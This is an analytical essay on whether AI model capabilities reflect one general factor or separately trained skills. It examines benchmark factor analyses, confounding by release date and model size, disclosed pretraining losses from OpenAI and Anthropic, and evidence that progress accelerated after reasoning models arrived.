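Burnham named the second component "Claudiness". A model scored higher on it by doing well on agentic benchmarks, in which it carries out office tasks, operates a computer or plays the factory-building game Factorio. Doing well on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems lowered its score. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

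He treats this as slight evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and made no similar effort in mathematics, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. On the deep reading, the investment in coding should have improved both. He thinks the amount developers spend on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, because that spending would make little sense if models improved in every field without it. But he adds that this training might still generalise well.

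The profile has lasted, at least in part. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' general ECI with separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations did better at software engineering than their general score implied. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. A defender of the deep reading could therefore say that developers make small adjustments around a large shared ability.

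These subject indices can show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics for their general level, or that a single model made an unusual jump. They can't show whether mathematics and coding have improved at different speeds over the years because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Burnham's second component is also based on incomplete data. He filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which could make benchmarks look more closely related than they are and hide smaller differences between companies.

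The size of the first component varies widely between studies, and the figures aren't directly comparable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, compared with half in Burnham's analysis. The first component will be larger when the benchmarks are similar to each other, or when the models range from very weak to very strong.

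### How release dates can create a general factor

Two skills can be strongly correlated across models even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose developers release four models in each of two years and test them all on coding and law.

| Model | Year | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| B | 1 | 46 | 48 |
| C | 1 | 48 | 46 |
| D | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| E | 2 | 52 | 52 |
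| F | 2 | 52 | 54 |
| G | 2 | 54 | 52 |
| H | 2 | 54 | 54 |

Among models released in the same year, the correlation between coding and law scores is 0. Across both years, it is 0.9. Each skill has a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the improvement between years, which both skills share, and 1 comes from differences between models released in the same year. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, 9/10.

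If ten unrelated skills behaved this way, the first principal component would capture 91% of the variation. An analyst could easily conclude that the models had one general ability, even though developers had improved ten separate skills at the same time. Within a single year, each of the ten components would capture 10%.

The same effect could influence real scores. Epoch AI notes that its data for one benchmark, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order.

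In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed scores from a public leaderboard from July 2026, using 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. He used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. When he extracted three factors, the first captured 74.5% of the shared variation, and release date accounted for about half the differences between models on that factor.

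Zhu then removed the time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, with a margin of error from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. When he kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24 points. The standard comparison with random data supported a single factor both before and after the adjustment.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found something similar in a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks. After he removed a straight-line time trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. In the invented example, the same adjustment would have left no general factor. Release dates therefore seem to inflate the general factor in real data, but they don't seem to be its only source.

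If one underlying ability has improved steadily over time, subtracting the time trend also removes most of the evidence for it. Zhu makes this point himself and says the trend contains real progress.

Krakauer also analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from the period after reasoning models arrived. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation, which the contingent reading would predict when a new training method improves some skills before others.

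The last figure is very weak evidence. With only four models, the first component would often explain more than half the variation even if the scores were random. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, so small errors can change their ranking. When Krakauer pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component stayed above 90% of the variation, presumably because the gap between old and new models outweighed the differences among the new ones.

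### Model size and who trained the model

Comparing models from the same year still leaves size as a confounder, because developers release small models alongside large ones. Larger models tend to do better at most things, and that alone would produce correlations between benchmark scores.

In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined open models' scores on 19 difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48, about three-quarters of its original value, after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

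Kearns also argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. A conventional analysis produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, while a new statistical model that included size produced two large factors with 41% and 36%. But the new model also used an S-shaped curve to relate ability to score. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor more than the inclusion of size did.

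Model size is also hard to classify as either a distortion or a cause of the correlation between benchmark scores. On the deep reading, a larger model has more of the one general ability. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues also predicts that larger models will do better across benchmarks, because they have room to learn more separate skills. If the correlation disappeared after adjusting for size, that would fit both accounts.

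*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the same public leaderboard. Anyone could submit a model, and many entries were modified versions of a few popular base models. Treating these versions as independent evidence would overstate how consistent the results are across unrelated models.

The identity of a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with about 4% for the model's architecture. Contributor identity is a proxy for differences in data, computing power and tuning that the leaderboard did not record, so the result can't show which of these was responsible. It agrees with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that training data matters more than architecture.

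Hardy and colleagues compared several possible factor structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. Size made little difference to most of the separate factors. Tuning models to follow instructions greatly raised the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. It also seemed to lower the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though much less consistently than it raised the IFEval factor.

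This is a problem for the strict deep reading, in which developers can only raise or lower one ability. It doesn't easily fit a purely contingent reading either, because increasing model size improved so many abilities at once. Developers seem able to move models along a shared path by making them larger, and off it through post-training.

### Overlapping skills without a single ability

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for more than a century. As Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that general intelligence explains this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations could arise because different tests draw on some of the same small abilities.

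Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test depends equally on 60 of them. If every pair of tests shares 36 skills, their scores will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. The first principal component of ten such tests would capture 64% of the variation in scores, even though the skills are unrelated.

AI benchmarks overlap in the skills they test. A mathematics question and a law question both require a model to understand English, keep track of several conditions and give its answer in the right format. Improving any of these skills would raise many scores, even if the path by which models gain capabilities depended on how they were trained. It would also raise scores on new benchmarks that needed the same skills, so a general index that predicts those scores well is not proof of a single ability.

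### Profiles with more than one dimension

The ADeLe Team, a group that studies AI evaluation, objects to using correlations to discover abilities. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model reads English equally well, reading will never appear as a factor, however much the benchmarks depend on it. Human abilities also have a fairly stable structure, while the set of AI models changes every few months. The team thinks this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed on whether there are one, two or three factors. It also objects that the ECI's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

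An alternative method, ADeLe, starts with 18 scales that experts defined in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. It measures how much of each ability a question demands, then finds the level of demand at which a model begins to fail. This gives each model a profile of 18 scores.

These profiles predicted which questions 15 models would answer correctly on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, ADeLe had a 0.73 to 0.85 chance of rating the first as more likely to be answered correctly, compared with 0.5 for guessing. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the profiles differ by model size, reasoning method and model family. Knowledge depended mostly on size, while logical reasoning and abstraction gained more from training models to reason at length.

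That difference is evidence that a model's training regime affects its abilities. Experts chose the number of scales, so having 18 of them is not evidence that there are 18 separate abilities. Scores on two scales can rise together whenever a model improves, even if the scales describe different things.

Researchers have also built a version of the ECI with four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version. But its data included human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science hard. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. Some of the extra dimensions may therefore describe how people differ from AI systems more than how AI systems differ from one another.

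The data were also too sparse to determine the four dimensions on their own. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated analyses gave different answers until the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every dimension, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The second assumption is reasonable for measuring individual models, but it assumes some of the common progress that is in dispute here. The four dimensions are a plausible description of current abilities, but they are weak evidence about whether those abilities must develop together.

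### Tests that could separate the readings

Burnham proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill. This would be more informative if the models were released within a few months of each other and had similar training compute. To avoid contamination, researchers could use a benchmark published after all the models had finished training. If the deep reading is right, the models' ECI scores should predict how they rank on it. If abilities are separate, the scores should predict the ranking poorly, unless the new benchmark shares component skills with the old ones.

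Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which a model plays the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and has a chance to learn from its mistakes. Epoch saw little evidence of learning in the systems it tested by July 2026. Learning from practice may be a separate ability that years of general progress had not produced, or the task may simply require more general ability than any of those models had. The benchmark can only help distinguish these explanations once some models succeed and others fail, because until then there is no ranking to compare with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

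In a related test on existing benchmarks, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors predicted better than the average with the simpler statistical methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

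A single average thus predicted scores very well, though a richer description could probably capture a little more structure. But when Zhu hid one agentic benchmark, he still used the other three as predictors. He did not hide all four together, which would have better tested whether general ability carries over to a different kind of work.

Even a strong result could still reflect shared effort, because companies may have trained for the new skill without saying so. Researchers can avoid this problem by training copies of one model on a single subject and measuring the effect on unrelated subjects, as Cheng and colleagues did with mathematics. Their results were mixed, but their models had about 14 billion parameters or fewer. Only the leading developers could repeat the experiment on their largest models.

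## What disclosed pretraining losses show

Most evidence about how training shapes ability comes from small models. In November 2026, however, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own. Outsiders can now check whether the ability of frontier models rises as pretraining loss falls, or depends more on what developers do after pretraining.

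### The argument that ability comes from pretraining

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in his post accompanying the company's figures that pretraining creates a model's general ability, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw it out. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also store it in less space, by giving the most likely continuations the shortest codes. Understanding what an unfamiliar program does helps a model predict its next line, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction should have to learn more about whatever produced the text.

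Pachocki matches each fall in loss with new abilities. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems.

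*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives more of the values, as well as scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
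| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. GPT-6.2's loss is 0.143 lower than GPT-4o's, so GPT-6.2 would assign a typical 100-token passage of this code about 1.6 million times as much probability (e^14.3).

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because loss stays useful for longer. GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and those older models would score almost nothing on today's tests. He wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can monitor their models better.

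If he is right, much of a model's path comes down to one number, whichever company trained it.

### Ability rose while loss barely changed

OpenAI's models fit this argument poorly. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but had nearly the same loss. In the table, which covers part of that period, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ in loss by only 0.002, yet their scores rose by 22 points.

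In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

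Pretraining still mattered. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was part of OpenAI's switch to reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

Pachocki explains the flat years by saying that GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing and that OpenAI built its reasoning models to draw that ability out. On this account, o1 and o3 were using up potential that pretraining had created by 2023. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support part of this account, since models with lower pretraining loss ended up stronger after the same reinforcement learning.

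This answer could explain any improvement at constant loss as hidden ability, so no series of losses could count against the theory. The theory needs a limit on how much ability developers can draw out of a base model with a given loss, and Pachocki doesn't offer one. OpenAI could look for that limit by giving GPT-4o's base model the post-training it used for GPT-6.2. If the result were still far weaker than GPT-6.2, pretraining would be the main constraint, but if it came close, most of the progress since 2024 would have come from later training.

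A rougher estimate is available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 reasoning models from their release dates and their base models' losses. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. His formula accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

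If two of these models have base models with equal loss but one came out a year later, Ivanov's formula gives the later model a score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that improvement came without a fall in loss (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

That is a large share, but reinforcement learning may not account for all of it. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including distillation from stronger models and training data that taught useful skills without improving prediction of the test text. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models.

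The timing of capability gains also fits poorly with a theory based on loss alone. Epoch AI found that capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) traces that speed-up to OpenAI's models in particular, whose loss was almost flat at the time.

### Whether anyone predicted the thresholds

Pachocki says plainly that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched them up afterwards.

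However, OpenAI was already relying on loss on its internal codebase before its models began to resolve open problems. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff about that model, records that they called the codebase their best held-out test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). This makes it less likely that the company picked the measure to suit its account.

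Even so, matching abilities to losses after the fact is weak evidence. Computing power, spending and the quality of post-training all rose over the same years, and anyone could draw up a similar list of thresholds for each. The first two steps on Pachocki's list are also missing from the published scale. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability.

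The mathematics result is stronger because the test was repeated and the outcome clearly changed. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs started when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. But the two models may also differ in post-training, and a single switch doesn't establish whether the breakthroughs would have started at a loss of 0.80 or 0.77.

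Pachocki makes one prediction, that he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. This seems hard to falsify, because new models so often do something new. A proper test would need a prediction, made before the training run finished, that specified an ability, a way to measure it and the loss at which it should appear.

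### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, plots the losses against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that join at a break. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes the unreleased model.

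The exact multiple is uncertain because the data cover only 13 models. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, and says that ECI scores did not speed up as much.

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer that increases model size and data at a steady rate should see smaller and smaller falls in loss. Any speed-up in the decline therefore means that something else changed, such as the growth rate of computing power, the quality of the methods or the way loss is measured.

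gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR's analysis should have considered a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had built up and then used computing power that had been waiting for a run that worked. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but treats it as the explanation that others have to beat.

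OpenAI's own account is similar. The company attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The figures fit a backlog quite well. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved in most models until 2026. METR's first trend line covers both the drop and the stall, so its slope of 0.022 a year mostly reflects the stall. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.041 a year, which is nearly twice the rate before the break but far less than seven times it.

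Release dates may exaggerate the break too. A company can release several models built on one old base model, then release a new base model soon after training it. Loss would appear to stall and then drop sharply, even if the company's research had advanced steadily.

If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas it should continue or get steeper if AI-assisted research was the main cause. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

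Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's plot as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working. GPT-4.5 is evidence for this, because it was a larger model and reached a lower loss during the stall. Raschka would still like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute in 2026 or just used more. For Anthropic, better methods seem to have been the larger factor. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

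### What could distort the figures

Loss per token depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. Suppose two models give a 40-byte line of code the same total probability, e^−8. If one tokenizer splits the line into ten tokens and the other into eight, the first model has a loss of 0.8 nats per token and the second a loss of 1.0, although they predicted the line equally well. Measured per byte, both models have the same loss, about 0.29 bits.

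OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers suspect that its series doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, the change would have hidden a real improvement of about 5%, which might account for some of the flat stretch. It wouldn't explain the break in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could drop sharply without a matching gain in general ability. The experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues give this worry some support, because changing the training data had very different effects on different kinds of test. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out sample is small, so the result is more likely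 to depend on quirks in one company's code.

Ivanov tested part of Ord's objection by measuring the loss of his open-weight models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his 52% estimate hardly changed when he switched between them. This suggests that loss on code is a reasonable guide to loss on other text, at least for those models. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on ordinary prose, which OpenAI could settle by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on general text.

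Developers' choices can also change loss without changing ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, however capable it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives more realistic examples, such as changing how quickly the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining. A developer could do this at almost no commercial cost, because customers never use the base model directly.

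The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code (the constant E in the scaling law) is also unknown, so we can't tell how much of the loss that could be removed was removed in the fall from 0.904 to 0.761.

| Assumed floor | Avoidable loss, GPT-4o | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 24% |
| 0.60 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 70% |

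Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow as models approach the floor, while each small improvement brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may well be right, but then the same fall in loss can bring different gains in ability. This also makes his theory even harder to disprove, because its defenders could attribute a future slowdown in loss to the floor and still expect new abilities.

### Comparing companies by their losses

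Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The shapes of the two curves are still comparable, because the units don't affect how many times faster a company's loss is falling than before.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's data | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
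| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

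Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The pace roughly doubled, which is a milder change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. Loss could have fallen faster for part of the 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, but these values show nothing like OpenAI's long stall and sudden plunge. Both companies' losses have fallen a long way, at a pace that seems to depend on each company's own research and setbacks.

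Anthropic's scores also moved somewhat independently of its losses in 2026. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) and a slightly lower score (175.8).

Microsoft has provided a rare direct comparison of its pretraining loss with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its loss is on the same scale as those of OpenAI's models, and it is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Few others could make this comparison, since Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission and access to its private code. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte on shared test data instead.

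The match shows that a second company can reach much the same loss, though Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI and may not have done so independently. It doesn't show whether the two base models can do the same things. Researchers would have to give both models the same post-training and compare them on a wide range of tasks to find out.

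## Whether the pace changed when training methods changed

The release of reasoning models is a rough natural experiment on whether a new training method changes the pace of progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released theirs by February 2025. If growing computing power moves every developer along the same path, progress should have continued at about the same pace. If the training method sets the pace, progress should have sped up, especially on the tasks that the new training rewarded.

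### Three trends that steepened and one that didn't

Epoch AI checked four measures of capability for a change in pace. It built two of them by merging results on individual questions into a single scale.

| Measure | What it covers | Data used for the first forecast | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Up to June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Software and research tasks of different lengths | Up to January 2024 | Yes |
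| Combined mathematics index | Competition problems and harder mathematics | Up to September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | Up to January 2025 | No |

A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested eight curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. The slowest curve was a straight line, which means a constant pace. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

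Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. This result held under four ways of choosing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. Two straight lines imply that the pace changed once and then held steady, while a curve that bends upwards implies that the pace keeps rising.

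Two OpenAI models show why separate trend lines help. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which does not write out reasoning before it answers, and two days later it released o3, a reasoning model. Epoch AI scores them at 137.4 and 146.8 on the ECI, and no single trend over time can fit both scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because OpenAI may have put more effort into o3 in other ways.

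A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML V2. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, which would explain why progress did not speed up. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

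The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up in the same way. The contingent reading predicts such a difference, but one measure that did not accelerate, with only a year of earlier data, is weak support for it.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

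Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer came into use together. Their effects are hard to separate because a model rewarded for correct answers often learns to reason for longer, which uses more computing power. Suppose a developer could test all four combinations of training (lighter or heavier reinforcement learning) and answer length (shorter or longer), with these invented scores.

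| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Light reinforcement learning | 40 | 45 |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | 50 | 75 |

Outsiders see only that the old model scores 40 and the new one 75, so they can't tell how much of the 35-point gain came from training. Even in the full table, the gain from training depends on answer length, because heavy reinforcement learning adds 10 points to short answers and 30 to long ones. Limiting how long a reasoning model may think doesn't recover the missing short-answer score, since a model that has learned to reason at length may do worse under a limit than one trained to answer briefly.

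The dates leave it unclear whether the pace changed when training methods changed. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the release of o1-preview. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that reasoned at length, or the estimated date may be wrong.

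The older scores are imprecise. GPT-4's ECI is 125.8, with an uncertainty range from 114.6 to 132.7. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the scores of o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 14 months apart. Any estimate of the pace before 2024 depends on a few models that researchers can't score precisely.

AI assistance probably did not cause the 2024 change. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down in a controlled trial. Later models seemed to speed developers up, but METR could no longer measure the effect reliably because some developers refused to take part or to include certain work.

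### How long a task a model can complete

METR's time horizon puts very different models on one scale by measuring tasks in human working time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark is easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, timed human experts on them and estimated how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

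chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and s controls how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person as long as its horizon. If the horizon is 60 minutes and s is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not the time the model spends working.

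METR's original 2025 analysis found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, or almost 11-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's figure of 40% faster growth would imply a doubling time of about five months if the earlier one was seven. Both the post and Epoch AI find that growth sped up, but by very different amounts.

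The tasks limit how precise any estimate can be. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 66 of the suite's 170 tasks take people 30 seconds or less, and only seven come from the set designed to take at least eight hours. The other 97 come from HCAST, a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions that may have been in models' training data. Those solutions could raise scores without making the trend steeper, unless newer models had seen more of them.

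By early 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left METR without a firm upper limit on its estimate for the model. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is about 16 times the bottom, a gap of four doublings, or 28 months of progress at the original pace. A later estimate was 719 minutes, just under 12 hours.

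The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis found that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed would *lower* its time horizon by about 25%. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

*My picture of the present in AI* describes the original suite as mostly saturated for measuring 50% horizons. The suite can still provide evidence of a speed-up after 2023, but it's poorly suited to detecting another one in 2026.

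### Domains that share a pace

METR's main suite covers software and research, so METR estimated time horizons for other subjects in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It had to use other groups' benchmarks, often with rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, so the figures for any one benchmark are noisy.

| Domain | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, contest mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
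| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable with office tasks | 0.6 doublings a year |

Horizons grew at broadly similar rates on science questions and programming contests, although the two seem to require quite different skills. Horizons on computer use also grew at a similar rate, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons in all three domains double every four months, models reach a given horizon on computer use about two years later than on the other two.

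Self-driving is the clear exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Driving systems also have different developers, data and training methods, so it is unclear whether progress is slower because driving is harder to improve or because of the training regime. METR also looked at questions about videos, where models could handle recordings about an hour long, but doubted that time horizon was a suitable measure because a question about a long video may be easy to answer.

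The shared pace across reasoning and software could come from one general ability or from developers working on all these subjects at once. Doubling times range from two to six months, which leaves room for large differences. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, compared with fourfold for one that doubles every six months.

Progress on real work may be slower than progress on tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the real research tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. That argument relies on a few months of internal data from one company, which can't establish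 a long-run trend.

### Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up more than a year after the change that Epoch AI found. METR staff examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

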